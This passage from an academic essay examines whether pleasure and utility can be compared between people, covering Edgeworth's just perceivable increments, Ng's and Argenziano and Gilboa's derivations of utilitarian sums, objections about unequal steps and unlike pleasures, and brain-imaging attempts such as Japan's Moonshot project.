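The economist Yew-Kwang Ng, in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (2024), asks readers to consider three situations. In the first you are as you are now, in the second a harmless ant has also bitten you, and in the third someone throws you into a pool of boiling water. You prefer them in that order, but the order doesn't show that avoiding the boiling water matters to you far more than avoiding the ant bite, probably thousands of times more. Most people would also agree that you care at least a hundred times as much about avoiding the water as Ng cares about avoiding an ant bite, and this unit comparison between two people is very hard to deny.

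Realism can explain the comparison simply, because boiling water hurts much more than an ant bite, whoever feels each one. Someone who thinks utility only represents preferences needs another explanation, since nothing in your preferences refers to Ng's. Ng admits that precise comparisons are difficult when the difference is smaller, but he thinks economists have mistaken this difficulty for impossibility. He compares them to the behaviorist psychologists, who excluded thoughts and feelings from psychology to make it more scientific and eventually had to let them back in.

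The example doesn't isolate pain, because a person in a pool of boiling water will probably die. Part of what makes it so much worse is the loss of a whole future, which a preference theorist or an objective list theorist can count too. We also can't infer from agreement about a hundredfold difference whether k is above or below 5/3, and would need an instrument to find out.

Ng (2004), in *Welfare Economics*, imagines that in several hundred or a thousand years neurologists may be able to correlate happiness accurately with some reaction in the brain and measure it with a "eudaimonometer". The economist Francis Edgeworth, in *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), had already imagined a "hedonimeter", a machine that continually records how much pleasure someone is feeling and plots it as a curve. The area under the curve over any period is the person's happiness during that period. To add one person's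 happiness to another's, we would need to measure both in the same units.

### Edgeworth's unit

Edgeworth's unit is the *just perceivable increment*, the smallest change in pleasure or satisfaction that a person can notice. He took the idea from psychophysics, then a new science, whose founder, Gustav Fechner, measured sensations by counting the noticeable steps between them. In an earlier article, *The Hedonical Calculus* (1879), Edgeworth stated as an axiom that a given amount of one being's pleasure can be equated with some amount of another's, and suggested that just perceivable increments are equal for all pleasures and all persons.

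In the 1881 book, Edgeworth starts with one person. If Ann prefers one just perceivable increment of pleasure to another, he argues, it must be because the first is more pleasant. But then the first contains at least two just perceivable increments, so it isn't a single increment. All of Ann's increments must therefore be equal. Edgeworth says this is no real deduction and calls the equality "a first principle incapable of proof". He compares it to the rule in probability that we should treat cases as equally likely when we are equally undecided about them.

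Edgeworth extended the axiom to different people, so that a just perceivable increment of pleasure has the same value whoever feels it. He was arguing against the economist William Stanley Jevons, who was willing to calculate with one person's pleasures but not to compare them with anyone else's. Edgeworth replied that comparing a person's own pleasures is just as hard, and for the same reasons. He granted that we feel our own pleasures and only infer other people's, but argued that we can make up for the lower accuracy by averaging more measurements.

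This is a fair reply to Jevons, who had already accepted the first principle for one person without proof. But averaging only removes errors that are sometimes too high and sometimes too low. If each of Ann's increments contains twice as much pleasure as each of Bo's, counting a million of them will not reveal the difference.

### Ng's derivation

In 1975 Ng tried to derive the equality of these units, and utilitarianism along with it, from something easier to accept. His main premise is the *Weak Majority Preference Criterion*. For an even number of people, it holds that if at least half of them prefer x to y, and nobody prefers y to x, then social welfare is higher in x. (For an odd number, it is enough that one person is no worse off in x and half of the others prefer it.)

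The criterion is stronger than it sounds because people can be worse off without noticing. Someone may be indifferent between 2 spoons of sugar in their coffee and 1.95, and between 1.95 and 1.9, yet prefer 2 to 1.9. So the half who don't prefer y to x may still be slightly worse off in x.

An example with four people shows how the derivation works. Let one unit be the largest change in a person's utility that they can't notice. If we raise persons 1 and 2 by slightly more than one unit and lower 3 and 4 by one unit, half of them notice a gain and nobody notices a loss, so social welfare rises. If we raise 1 and 2 by one unit and lower 3 and 4 by slightly more, social welfare falls. Assuming social welfare changes smoothly with people's utilities, it must stay the same when all four changes are exactly one unit. We then repeat the argument with the four people paired differently.

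| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise 1 and 2, lower 3 and 4 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Raise 1 and 3, lower 2 and 4 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| **Overall change** | **+2** | **0** | **0** | **−2** |

Neither step changed social welfare, so the two together didn't either. But person 1 has gained two units and person 4 has lost two, and both changes are large enough to notice. We could have chosen any two people and any starting point, so a gain of two units for one person always balances a loss of two units for another. Social welfare is therefore the plain sum of everybody's utility, measured in these units.

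It is a psychological fact that people can't notice very small differences, and the smoothness assumption is mostly technical. The criterion is a moral premise, because experiments can show which changes people notice but not whether a gain that half of them notice should outweigh a loss that the other half don't notice.

For a hedonic realist, the criterion may even be false. A hedonimeter might show that persons 1 and 2 notice changes in pleasure of one unit, while persons 3 and 4 notice only changes of ten units or more. We could then take almost ten units from each of persons 3 and 4 to give persons 1 and 2 slightly more than one unit each. This would count as an improvement under the criterion, even though most of the pleasure taken would be lost. A realist who cares about total pleasure can accept the criterion only if everybody's noticeable steps contain the same amount of pleasure,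 which is Edgeworth's axiom again. People who aren't realists can accept it as a fair way of treating one another, but then their view of fairness determines k.

### What Ann and Bo can't tell apart

Argenziano and Gilboa (2018), in *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism*, reach the same conclusion as Ng with a different argument. They also argue that people's ordinary choices contain enough information to compare gains between people. This seems to contradict the case of Ann and Bo, which showed that someone who could predict all their choices would still not have k.

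The difference is that textbook economics assumes people can detect any difference, however small. Argenziano and Gilboa use a more realistic model from the psychologist Duncan Luce, in which a person prefers x to y only when

u(x) − u(y) > δ,

where δ is the smallest difference in utility that moves them to choose. We can still double all the numbers u, but we have to double δ as well, so the number of noticeable steps between x and y stays the same.

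In the original case, Ann's gain from x was 1 and Bo's gain from y was 0.6. Suppose Ann's δ is 0.1 everywhere on her scale and Bo's is 0.05 everywhere on his. Ann then gains 10 steps from x and Bo gains 12 from y. If we count each step equally, k is 2 and y has the larger sum. If we double Bo's numbers, his δ becomes 0.1 and his gain becomes 1.2, which is still 12 steps. A superintelligence could discover these numbers by modeling Ann and Bo.

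Argenziano and Gilboa need an axiom they call Consistency to conclude that Ann's steps should count the same as Bo's. Under this axiom, when a change affects only one person's goods, society should prefer it if and only if that person does. The "if" part is ordinary respect for people's preferences, and the "only if" part requires society to ignore any difference that the person can't notice.

Surprisingly, the sum follows from this. Society in their model also has a smallest difference that it responds to. By Consistency, an improvement for Ann reaches society's threshold exactly when it reaches hers, whatever everybody else has, and the same is true of Bo. One step for Ann must then raise social welfare by as much as one step for Bo, so social welfare is the sum of each person's utility divided by that person's δ. Without the "only if" part, society could weight some people's steps more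 heavily, or combine them in some way other than adding. The equal weights therefore come from a rule about what society should disregard. Argenziano and Gilboa acknowledge that some assumption about comparing different people's steps is unavoidable, and they summarize theirs as "one person, one jnd" (just noticeable difference).

They think Consistency is easier to accept than Ng's criterion, which seems to assume that utilities should be added, because it counts people. In a society of two, his criterion would also let society take a cent from one person who wouldn't notice the loss if the other would notice the gain, and they find this deceptive. In a reply, Ng argues that the two results are equivalent and that their own utility sum approves the same transfer. He also observes that Consistency is compelling only if people care only about their own goods. If Ann's new car annoys Bo, for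 example, society should consider Bo as well as Ann.

Preferences can also yield units other than noticeable steps. Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, start from cases where some good raises each person's utility by t whenever the person gets t more units of it. That good can then serve as a common measure, and they extend the idea to more abstract changes in the state of society. They don't claim that the resulting numbers reflect what anybody feels. For people who maximize expected utility, several rival rules, including the zero-one rule and a rule that multiplies people's utilities, are sums in different units of this kind. These rules can lead to different decisions, and choosing between them takes further economic or moral considerations. So a common unit can be well defined and still not measure a quantity that people share.

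### People who notice more

Argenziano and Gilboa's rule gives sensible answers in many everyday cases. A disabled driver notices every extra hundred meters between the parking spot and the door, while other drivers might not. An extra $100 makes many noticeable differences to a starving person and perhaps none to a rich one.

It is less appealing when the people who notice more are already privileged. If a connoisseur and a novice are to share two bottles of wine, one exquisite and one ordinary, the connoisseur gets the better bottle because he notices more steps in quality between them. Yet he may have developed his taste by being rich enough to drink good wine for years. Argenziano and Gilboa respond that tastes can develop. In a two-period version of their model, it can be better to give the novice some of the good wine now, so that both people can appreciate it later. This does not help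 people who will always notice less.

A realist should worry instead that a mind could distinguish more levels of pleasure without feeling more pleasure, just as a dimmer switch with a hundred settings doesn't necessarily control a brighter lamp than one with ten.

Edgeworth was willing to count some beings for more than others. Baccini (2025), in *Edgeworth's exact and naturally weighted evolutionary utilitarianism*, reconstructs the model from Edgeworth's first book, published in 1877. Each being's pleasure depends on how much stimulus (roughly, resources) it receives, and each further unit adds less pleasure than the one before. Edgeworth multiplies the result by the being's "capacity for pleasure". Suppose pleasure grows with the logarithm of resources, and one person has twice the capacity of another. To get the most total pleasure from 90 units of resources, we would give the first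 person 60 and the second 30.

Edgeworth thought that capacity for pleasure rises with a being's place in the order of evolution. He wrote that a famous gorilla called Mr. Pongo was never meant to count for one. He applied the same reasoning to human races, sexes and classes, and Baccini argues that the whole system used the apparent neutrality of science to justify existing hierarchies. Edgeworth's evidence was thin. In the 1879 article he relies partly on a remark by Alfred Barratt, another writer on ethics, that higher beings generally seem to have a greater capacity for pleasure.

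A modern realist can reject all of this as bad psychology. But if pleasure has real amounts, some minds may get far more of it than others from the same resources. Nozick imagined a "utility monster", a being that enjoys everything so much more than we do that utilitarians would have to give it whatever it wants. Skyrms and Narens point out that the example assumes a unit of pleasure common to the monster and its victims, and on their account no such unit exists. Realists think one does, so on their view the monster is possible. Finding it unacceptable to give the monster everything is a reason not to maximize total pleasure, but it isn't evidence that the monster's pleasures and ours lack a common unit.

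### Whether the steps are equally large

Edgeworth's unit also depends on every noticeable step being the same size, even within one mind. Fechner proposed that the strength of a sensation grows with the logarithm of the stimulus. He reasoned that a stimulus has to grow by a constant proportion before we notice the change, and that each noticeable step adds the same amount of sensation. Experiments can test the first claim, but the second is an assumption. *The Utility-Maximizing Model of Rationality* asks what grounds anyone could have for concluding that the step from weightlessness to a just noticeable weight feels as large as the next step up.

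Suppose the smallest increase in a stimulus that someone can notice is 10%. There are about 24 noticeable steps between a stimulus of 1 and a stimulus of 10, and another 24 between 10 and 100. If every step adds the same amount of sensation, the sensation grows equally over both ranges. If the sensation is instead proportional to the stimulus, it grows ten times as much over the second range. The person can tell the same stimuli apart in both cases.

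This could matter a great deal for extreme suffering. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy (2023) propose that human pleasures and pains cover an enormous range of intensities. If they are right, a noticeable step near the top may be far larger than one near the bottom, and counting steps would make the worst pains look much milder than they are. Ng's own example is awkward for his unit. An ant bite is noticeable, so it counts as at least one step. Boiling water can then be thousands of times worse only if there are thousands of noticeable steps of pain between them, or if most of the difference comes from how long the pain lasts or from dying.

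Edgeworth argued that a larger increment would really be two increments, but this holds only if a person's sensitivity is the same at every level of pleasure and pain. Suppose the smallest change Ann can perceive is 1 unit when she is comfortable and 3 units when she is in agony. The change in agony is three times as large, but she couldn't perceive any part of it by itself, so it is still one increment.

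Another reply is that a noticeable step must be the smallest possible amount of pleasure, because a difference nobody can feel is no difference in feeling. The coffee drinker is a counterexample. If 2 spoons of sugar give exactly as much pleasure as 1.95, and 1.95 exactly as much as 1.9, then 2 can't give more pleasure than 1.9. But the drinker notices that it does. Ng's derivation also relies on unnoticeable differences, since it adds two of them to get a noticeable one. So realists seem to need amounts of pleasure smaller than a noticeable step. They can keep real amounts and treat noticeable steps as rough evidence of them, but then they lose Edgeworth's unit.

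### Whether pleasures have anything in common

A more basic objection is that pleasures have no common property to measure. Lying in a hot bath, finishing a proof and hearing that a rival has failed can all be pleasant, but they don't seem to feel alike. According to *The Unity and Commensurability of Pleasures and Pains* (2013), the standard form of this *heterogeneity objection* is that we talk as if all pleasures shared some property, but they don't, so we can't use that property to compare them. If this is right, it is a problem even for comparing Ann's own pleasures with each other.

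*AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes two replies. The philosopher Ben Bramble thinks there is a distinctive feeling of pleasure, which is easy to overlook because it can be very faint and comes in tiny bits scattered throughout an experience. Others think pleasure is like the volume of a sound. Loud things don't all make the same sound, but every sound has a volume, and we can tell that a trumpet is louder than a violin. Similarly, every experience might have a degree of pleasantness, although pleasure is not a particular sensation.

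The comparison with volume answers the objection fairly well for a single mind but less well for two, because Ann's ability to rank the trumpet and the violin by loudness doesn't show whether the trumpet sounds as loud to her as it does to Bo.

Some philosophers instead think an experience is pleasant because the person having it likes it or wants it to continue. Broi (2026), in *The Subjectivity Argument against the Intrinsic Value of Pleasure*, discusses the argument that, if pleasure essentially involves such attitudes, its value is subjective. If attitudes do explain pleasure, the amount of Ann's pleasure would presumably depend on how strongly she likes the experience, so comparing her pleasure with someone else's would again require comparing the strengths of their preferences.

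Even a single pain may have more than one intensity. In *Pain Intensities* (2026), Soland separates how strong a pain is as a sensation from how unpleasant it is, citing a study in which hypnotic suggestion changed the unpleasantness independently of the sensation. Soland also argues that the strength of the sensation doesn't simply reflect the strength of the stimulus. Heat usually becomes painful at about 108°F. If we sensed only temperature, 108° should feel slightly more intense than 106°, but the intensity rises sharply at the threshold. Soland proposes that the intensity of the sensation reflects how much attention the brain gives to the harmful stimulus, which would also explain why distraction weakens pain. A hedonimeter that measured this kind of intensity might therefore be measuring attention. Realists can say that unpleasantness is the quantity that matters, but they would need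 a way to measure it separately.

Edgeworth's calculation also multiplies intensity by time, which he called "an affair of clockwork". He knew that an hour can seem longer or shorter, but thought the correction was probably small. The correction might be enormous for minds that work at different speeds. In *Welfare and Felt Duration* (2025), Mogensen notes that a pied flycatcher can see a light flickering 146 times a second, while people stop seeing the flicker at about 60. A digital copy of a human brain could conceivably live through many lifetimes in a few hours. If the badness of a pain depends on how long it feels, an hour of pain could be vastly worse for such a mind than for us.

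Mogensen argues that felt duration doesn't matter in itself. One plausible theory is that time seems to slow down in a car crash because our thoughts speed up relative to the events around us. But a pain isn't worse just because someone's thoughts are racing while it lasts. He reaches the same conclusion about a second theory, based on perception, though he can't rule out that felt duration would matter on some theory not yet proposed. If he is right, realists can measure the duration of pleasure and pain by the same clock for every mind, and the remaining problem is comparing intensity.

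### From brain measurements to amounts of welfare

Even if pleasures share a real quantity and an extrapolator has complete models of Ann's and Bo's brains, it needs a *bridging principle* to compare how well off they are. This is a premise about how much welfare corresponds to a given quantity measured in a brain. One candidate is that a minute of a certain kind of neural activity, at a certain strength, corresponds to the same amount of welfare in anyone. Edgeworth's axiom is a similar premise about noticeable steps in pleasure.

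The natural way to find a bridging principle is to see how the activity varies with people's reports of their feelings. This can work well for one person, but it doesn't show how one person's pleasure compares with another's. Suppose Ann's rating of her pleasure goes up by one point for every 10 units of activity, while Bo's goes up by one point for every 20. The Mozart concert would raise Ann's rating by 3 points and Bo's by 2.

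| | Ann | Bo |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in rating | **3** | 2 |
| Increase in activity | 30 | **40** |

If a unit of activity is the same amount of pleasure in everyone, Bo would enjoy the concert more. If a point on the rating scale is the same amount of pleasure in everyone, Ann would enjoy it more. Both principles fit every rating and every measurement of activity we could collect from them.

Psychologists know that ratings are a weak basis for such comparisons. *The Measurement of Pleasure and Pain* reports that older methods of measuring sensations don't give valid comparisons between individuals, though it says the field is making progress. In *Improving Numerical Measures of Human Feelings*, Garagnani, Schweinhardt and colleagues (2025) note that critics say numerical scales lack an objective foundation, while defenders say they perform well in practice. But good performance wouldn't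 help us choose between the two principles here, because they imply the same ratings.

A complete model would show causes as well as correlations. It might show, for example, that Bo gives low ratings because he grew up in a family that disapproved of enthusiasm, and that this habit affects what he says but not what he feels. We would then have good reason to discount his ratings. But the model can show that the habit doesn't affect his feelings only if we already know which processes in his brain are those feelings.

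Realists can reply that scientists have solved problems like this before. Edgeworth, following Jevons, thought the study of pleasure might be like the study of heat before it became exact. People once judged heat mainly by how warm things felt, and then physicists found a quantity that explained those feelings and a great deal else. Perhaps some brain process will explain what people choose, learn, attend to and say about their pleasures so well that the best theory identifies it with pleasure. Scientists would then have discovered the link between brain activity and feeling rather than assumed it.

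The realist's best hope is that pleasure and pain are quantities shared by all minds, and a complete brain model would help greatly in pursuing it. But we can observe the consequences of a mistake about which of two bodies is hotter, because they exchange heat when they touch. If Bo's pleasure is in fact twice as large as we think, we could observe no such consequences, because his brain and Ann's will behave just as the model predicts. To justify using the same conversion rate for both, we have to rely on something like Harsanyi's principle of unwarranted differentiation, which is reasonable when the processes really are the same, but harder to apply as brains become less alike.

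Researchers can inspect every part of a language model and still not know whether it feels anything, or how much. *Do bots feel bad?* (2026) assesses the evidence, including a study by Ren and colleagues that asked 56 models questions such as which of two experiences had made them happier. Across 42 models, these comparisons had an average correlation of 0.47 with another measure based on self-reports, and the measures agreed better in more capable models. Ren and colleagues present this as evidence of "functional" pleasure and pain, but take no position on whether the models consciously feel anything. The agreement is a reason to think that the measures track something, but concluding that they track an amount of feeling requires a further premise.

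A bridging principle must also relate amounts of feeling to welfare. Ng holds that happiness is ultimately the only thing valuable in itself, so for him measuring happiness measures welfare. Others would accept every hedonimeter reading but disagree about what it implies. If the hedonimeter showed that Ann gets more pleasure from friends who secretly despise her than Bo gets from friends who love him, Ng could conclude that Ann's friendships are better for her than Bo's are for him. Nozick could reject that conclusion without disputing any facts about their brains.

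## What brain measurements have compared so far

A few neuroscientists have tried to compare people's utilities by scanning their brains. Most use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen as a rough sign of how active each part of the brain is. The signals they record rise and fall with what people choose or say, but don't measure pleasure directly as a hedonimeter would, so the researchers need a bridging principle to compare people's utilities.

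### A yen in two kinds of household

Kaosu Matsumori made the most direct attempt to compare utility between people, at the University of Tokyo between 2020 and 2023. Many people think a poor person gets more out of a given sum of money than a rich person does, and he looked for this difference in the brain. He describes the work in a Japanese report, *Interpersonal comparison of utility based on functional brain imaging, and its application to income redistribution* (2021). Participants lay in a scanner and did a task in which they could win money. In two regions near the front of the brain, the anterior cingulate cortex and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the signal varied with utility in the economist's sense. Matsumori found that this signal changed more per yen in people from poorer households.

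He also asked impartial observers to judge how much utility a yen brings to people with household incomes up to the median and to people with higher incomes. They judged it to be about twice as much for the poorer group. Using a Bayesian analysis, Matsumori found that the scan results agreed with the observers' judgments. He then planned to measure about 60 people from different economic backgrounds and divide money among them according to the results. By the end of the project, he had made such a payout, which he considers the first use of a scientific method of comparing utilities to decide who gets what.

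If this works, it gives us an exchange rate. Suppose a yen is worth twice as much to Ann, whose household is poor, as to Bo, whose household is well off. Giving Ann ¥1,000 then adds as much utility as giving Bo ¥2,000. Total utility therefore rises if we take ¥1,500 from Bo to give Ann ¥1,000, and falls if we take ¥2,500.

The bridging principle is that a given percentage change in the signal from these two regions corresponds to the same utility in everybody. Matsumori supports it with the observers' agreement, which he thinks suggests that the method extends our ordinary sense of how much things matter to other people. People came to trust early thermometers in much the same way, because the readings agreed with touch where touch was reliable.

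I think the agreement is some evidence, but it concerns only one ratio between two groups. Suppose a unit of signal corresponds to twice as much utility in extroverts as in introverts, and extroverts are equally common among rich and poor. The ratio between the income groups would be the same, and the observers would still agree with it. But any comparison between an extrovert and an introvert would be off by a factor of two. The observers would miss this error because they compared people by income, not temperament.

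The signal also depends on more than neural activity. Blood flow responds more strongly to a given amount of activity in some people than in others, and the response changes with age. Baselines may also differ. *Wealthier men show higher metabolism in brain regions controlling reward and stress*, a PsyPost article, describes brain scans in which men with higher family incomes used more glucose in several regions, including the anterior cingulate. fMRI doesn't measure glucose, so this may not matter for Matsumori's results. But the same increase is a smaller percentage of a higher baseline, so an increase of 3 is 3% of 100 but 2.5% of 120. A baseline difference of that size could not account for a ratio of two, though it could shift the figure.

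### Japan's Moonshot project

Matsumori is now part of a larger project in Moonshot, a Japanese government research program. The Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST) sets out the project's aims in *Maximizing well-being and agency on the basis of interpersonal comparison of brain indicators*. By 2032 the researchers are to propose a new way of evaluating policies by reading people's pleasure and aspiration "like body temperature from brain activity". They plan to start with transport policy in smart cities.

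The project's rationale comes from social choice theory. In JST's *Developing technology for inter-personal comparison of pleasure and aspiration by human brain indicators* (2023), Matsumori and two colleagues cite Arrow's theorem and accept that people's utilities can't be compared from behavior alone. They also write that no scientific method of comparing people's pleasure exists, although Matsumori's Tokyo study had already ended. The project's two targets, pleasure and aspiration, are based on Sen's distinction between a person's well-being and their agency, which is their freedom to decide what to pursue. Pleasure is supposed to be the feeling that accompanies well-being, and aspiration the feeling that accompanies agency.

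The project's manager, Kenji Matsumoto (2024) of Tamagawa University, describes its results up to March 2025 in an annual report of the same name. Matsumori's team used data from the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development study, which has scanned thousands of young Americans. To measure desire for the money, they used the brain's response while a participant prepared to act, and to measure pleasure, they used the response when the participant learned the outcome. Participants of higher socioeconomic status showed more desire and less pleasure.

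So the same set of scans supports opposite comparisons. A hedonist who accepts these labels should conclude that poorer participants got more out of the money. Someone who thinks that satisfying a stronger desire is worth more should conclude that richer participants did. The first conclusion needs the bridging principle that equal responses to the outcome mean equal pleasure, and the second needs the principle that equal responses during preparation mean equal desire. Matsumoto notes that the result differs from what social scientists had supposed, and says that continuing discussions with philosophers confirmed the interpretation.

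The team has also built a measure that estimates pleasure from a weighted combination of activity in many brain regions. Its estimates have a correlation of about 0.8 with pleasure, which is very accurate by the field's standards. But a correlation can't supply k. If we calculate it separately for each person, doubling all of Bo's numbers doesn't change the correlation. If we calculate it across people, someone must already have put different people's pleasure on a common scale.

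Another group in the project uses magnetoencephalography, which measures the magnetic fields of active neurons and tracks them much more closely in time. Their results suggest, as Matsumori's did, that people on lower incomes get more pleasure from the same winnings. About 40 healthy people chose between gambles, and prospect theory fitted their choices better than expected utility did. In prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed, people judge gains and losses from a reference point and give too much weight to small probabilities. If people choose this way, they violate von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, so it is less clear which scale a brain signal should match, even within one person.

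Another of the project's measures, the blood level of ghrelin, a hormone connected with hunger, has the same units for everyone. Hiroshi Yamada's group took 32 blood samples from four monkeys before and after meals, and found that ghrelin levels fell after the monkeys had eaten. They propose the level as an objective measure of hunger. But to conclude that two animals with the same level are equally hungry, we must also assume that their brains respond to the hormone in the same way.

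JST's *Comprehensive understanding of utility representation in primate brain for interindividual comparison* also describes an experiment in which Yamada and a colleague gave monkeys and humans similar gambles. The two species valued the gambles in very similar ways, which makes monkeys a better model for studying human choice. But the result doesn't show how to convert one species' utility into the other's, because Ann and Bo could accept exactly the same gambles and still differ in how much they stood to gain.

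By 2026 the project had prototypes of its brain measures and was preparing to use them outside the laboratory. Matsumoto had planned small trials in schools from 2025. Matsumori's team had designed an online task that records choices and reaction times and uses a webcam to estimate facial expressions and changes in heart rate. The team hoped to compare people's utilities this way without a scanner. For its March 2026 meeting, the Japan Human Brain Mapping Society accepted a presentation by Matsumori, now at Hitotsubashi University, on comparing people's utilities by decoding activity in the brain's reward networks.

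### Playing for points

Other researchers found no link between income and the brain's response to reward. In *A brief child-friendly reward task reliably activates the ventral striatum*, Peckins, Westerman and colleagues (2022) scanned 464 Americans aged 7 to 19 and a second group of 27 children while they turned over cards to win or lose points. Many of the participants came from poor families or neighborhoods. Winning strongly activated the ventral striatum, a region deep in the brain that responds to rewards, but the response did not vary with family income relative to need.

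Earlier findings on this question are mixed. Peckins and colleagues expected, partly because of previous research, that young people from better-off households would respond more, the reverse of what Matsumori found in Tokyo. They used points partly because they cite work suggesting that how rewarding money is may depend on a person's background.

Their result doesn't contradict Matsumori's, because a child from a rich family doesn't start with more points. If equal activity in the ventral striatum means equal pleasure, children from rich and poor families enjoyed the game about equally, which is plausible. But the researchers told about half of the larger group beforehand that points would earn a prize, and the rest found out only afterwards. The response was the same in both halves. Points may have been exciting enough by themselves, or the striatum may respond to how an outcome compares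 with the others in the game, whatever those outcomes are worth. In the second case, we can't infer from equal responses that the children felt equal pleasure.

### Signals that rescale

The clearest evidence that neurons track utility comes from single animals. Stauffer, Lak and Schultz (2014), in *Dopamine Reward Prediction Error Responses Reflect Marginal Utility*, gave two monkeys choices between certain and risky amounts of juice. They set the utility of 0.1 ml at 0 and of 1.2 ml at 1. On one day a monkey was indifferent between 0.76 ml for certain and an even chance of 0.1 ml or 1.2 ml, so the utility of 0.76 ml was 0.5. They used further gambles to measure the rest of the utility curve, which was steepest in the middle.

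Stauffer and colleagues then recorded from 83 dopamine neurons while giving the monkeys 0.15 ml more juice than they expected on average. The neurons responded about twice as strongly when the extra juice came in the middle of the range as when it came near either end. The monkeys' choices suggested that a little more juice was also worth the most to them in the middle.

This looks much like Matsumori's finding that a yen produces a larger signal in people to whom a yen presumably matters more. But each monkey's choices gave an independent check on its neural signals, and no such check exists between two animals. Stauffer and colleagues call comparing utility between subjects "generally implausible" because subjects have no common anchor points, and they did not even average the two monkeys' data. Gains and losses are hard to compare even within one animal, because dopamine neurons fire slowly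 at baseline and so have about five times as much room to speed up as to slow down. A principle that counted each change in firing equally would make losses look much too small.

Another difficulty is that neurons adjust to the rewards available. In 2005 Philippe Tobler and colleagues found that 0.15 ml of juice made dopamine neurons fire more when the alternative was 0.05 ml and less when it was 0.5 ml. In 2009 Camillo Padoa-Schioppa showed that neurons in monkeys' orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, adjust their sensitivity to the range of values available. Their firing varied by about the same amount whether that range was narrow or wide, so each unit of value changed their firing less when the range was wide.

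Suppose Ann and Bo each have a neuron that fires 20 more spikes per second for the best prize on offer than for the worst.

| | Ann | Bo |
|---|---|---|
| Range of prizes | ¥0 to ¥1,000 | ¥0 to ¥4,000 |
| Rise in firing over the whole range | 20 | 20 |
| Rise in firing per ¥100 | **2** | **0.5** |

Ann gets four times as much out of ¥100 as Bo does, judging by how much their neurons fire per yen. But if they swapped games, their neurons would adjust and the comparison would reverse.

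The same thing happens in human brain scans. In 2014 Karin Cox and Joseph Kable scanned people who were choosing between a fixed payment now and various later payments. In the ventral striatum and another region, the signal rose more steeply with value when the later payments covered a narrow range than when they covered a wide one. Cox and Kable pointed out that this affects how to interpret value signals from different people as well as different situations.

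This adaptation could count either for or against Matsumori. If brains adapted completely to the prizes in the scanner, and everybody faced the same prizes, rich and poor participants should have shown the same change in signal per yen. They didn't, so something else must have differed, perhaps how much they valued the money. But people may also adapt over the years to the sums they usually deal with. A rich person, used to a wider range of sums, would then show a smaller signal per yen whether or not she enjoys the money less.

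A brain signal that always fills its range works much like Freeman's zero-one rule. If we treated equal shares of the range as equal utility, a better prize that nobody wins would reduce the measured value of the prizes people do win, just as an impossible outcome reduced the measure of Bob's interest in Alice's death.

Preferences don't seem to rescale so easily. When Stauffer and colleagues repeated their measurements using only 0 to 0.5 ml of juice, they got the first part of the original curve, not a compressed copy of the whole. So an extrapolator would have to measure the range to which each person's neurons have adapted and correct for it, and a complete brain model would help with that. The correction would make each person's signal consistent across situations, but someone would still have to decide how to convert one person's corrected signal into another's.

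### Weighing two other people's tastes

Anyone who chooses which of two friends should get a concert ticket has compared them somehow, and that comparison must happen somewhere in the brain. Alexander Soutschek and colleagues looked for it in an experiment they published in 2024, which Haseltine describes in *How Your Brain Makes Utilitarian Decisions*. Each of 46 participants rated some foods, and the researchers picked one that the participant liked more (A) and one they liked less (B). In the scanner, participants first chose between different amounts of A and B for themselves. Then, in 312 trials, they predicted the choices of two other people who had opposite preferences between the foods, gaining 10 for each correct prediction and losing 10 for each wrong one.

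Finally, participants made choices for the two people. For example, they could give the first person 1 portion of A and the second 5 of B, or the first person 5 of A and the second 1 of B. The researchers didn't tell participants what to aim for or reward them for any particular choice.

This example isolates a unit comparison. Let a be what a portion of A is worth to the first person, and b what a portion of B is worth to the second. If value is proportional to amount, the first option has a total of a + 5b and the second has 5a + b, so the first has the larger total exactly when b is greater than a. By watching each person choose, participants could learn how many portions of one food that person would trade for a portion of the other. They couldn't learn whether b is greater than a, just as Ann's and Bo's choices don't determine k. Any participant trying to choose the larger total therefore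 had to assume how a compares with b.

Participants behaved as if they put the two other people's preferences on a common scale. In the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the same pattern of activity represented how much each of these people valued an option, even though their tastes were opposed. This pattern differed from the one for the participant's own preferences. Soutschek and colleagues found that the shared pattern also represented an option's total value to the two people.

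The experiment found a common scale in the observer's brain, but it provides no evidence about whether the two people observed share one. An observer could represent two people's gains on the same scale and still be wrong about which is larger. To infer a fact about the two people from the observer's brain, we would have to assume that gains are equal whenever an observer's brain represents them as equal. That is hard to accept, because different observers may represent the same two gains differently.

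Observers differ in how well they judge other people. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Neural representations in mPFC and insula encode individual differences in estimating others' preferences*, showed participants someone's face and asked them to guess whether that person would like various items. The researchers could score each guess because they knew what the person liked. Nobody can score an observer's exchange rate between two people's utilities this way, because there is no record of the correct rate.

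It is also unclear how much the comparison depends on this part of the brain. *Dorsomedial and ventromedial prefrontal cortex lesions differentially impact social influence and temporal discounting* (2025) describes people with damage to the medial prefrontal cortex who had to learn how impatient other people were. They predicted those people's choices correctly 79 to 80% of the time, against 81 to 85% for healthy people and 78 to 80% for people with damage elsewhere. So people can learn others' preferences quite well with a damaged medial prefrontal cortex. They might still have trouble weighing one person's preferences against another's, which this experiment didn't test.

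The result of Soutschek and colleagues is still useful to an extrapolator. Freeman argued that since people make such comparisons, there must be an algorithm for making them, and Soutschek and colleagues seem to have found part of it. A machine could measure the rate that each observer uses, but it would then have one rate per observer and face the familiar problem of combining them.

### One pattern for everyone's pleasure

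If the people observed share a common scale, it would have to show up in each person's response to their own experiences. In 2014 Junichi Chikazoe and colleagues scanned people's brains while they looked at pictures and tasted liquids, and asked how pleasant or unpleasant each one was. Activity in the orbitofrontal cortex followed the ratings in much the same way for pictures as for tastes. The pattern was similar enough between people that the researchers could use other people's scans to predict a person's ratings better than chance.

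A beautiful view and a sweet drink feel very different, but the brain seems to represent their pleasantness in a similar way. This is some evidence against the heterogeneity objection, that pleasures have nothing in common to measure, and a good reason to think that Ann's pleasure and Bo's are the same kind of thing.

The researchers fitted their model to ratings of pleasure, so it predicts ratings. A given brain pattern could still be a different amount of pleasure in different people. To use the predictions to compare people's pleasure, we would have to assume that people who give the same rating feel the same amount.

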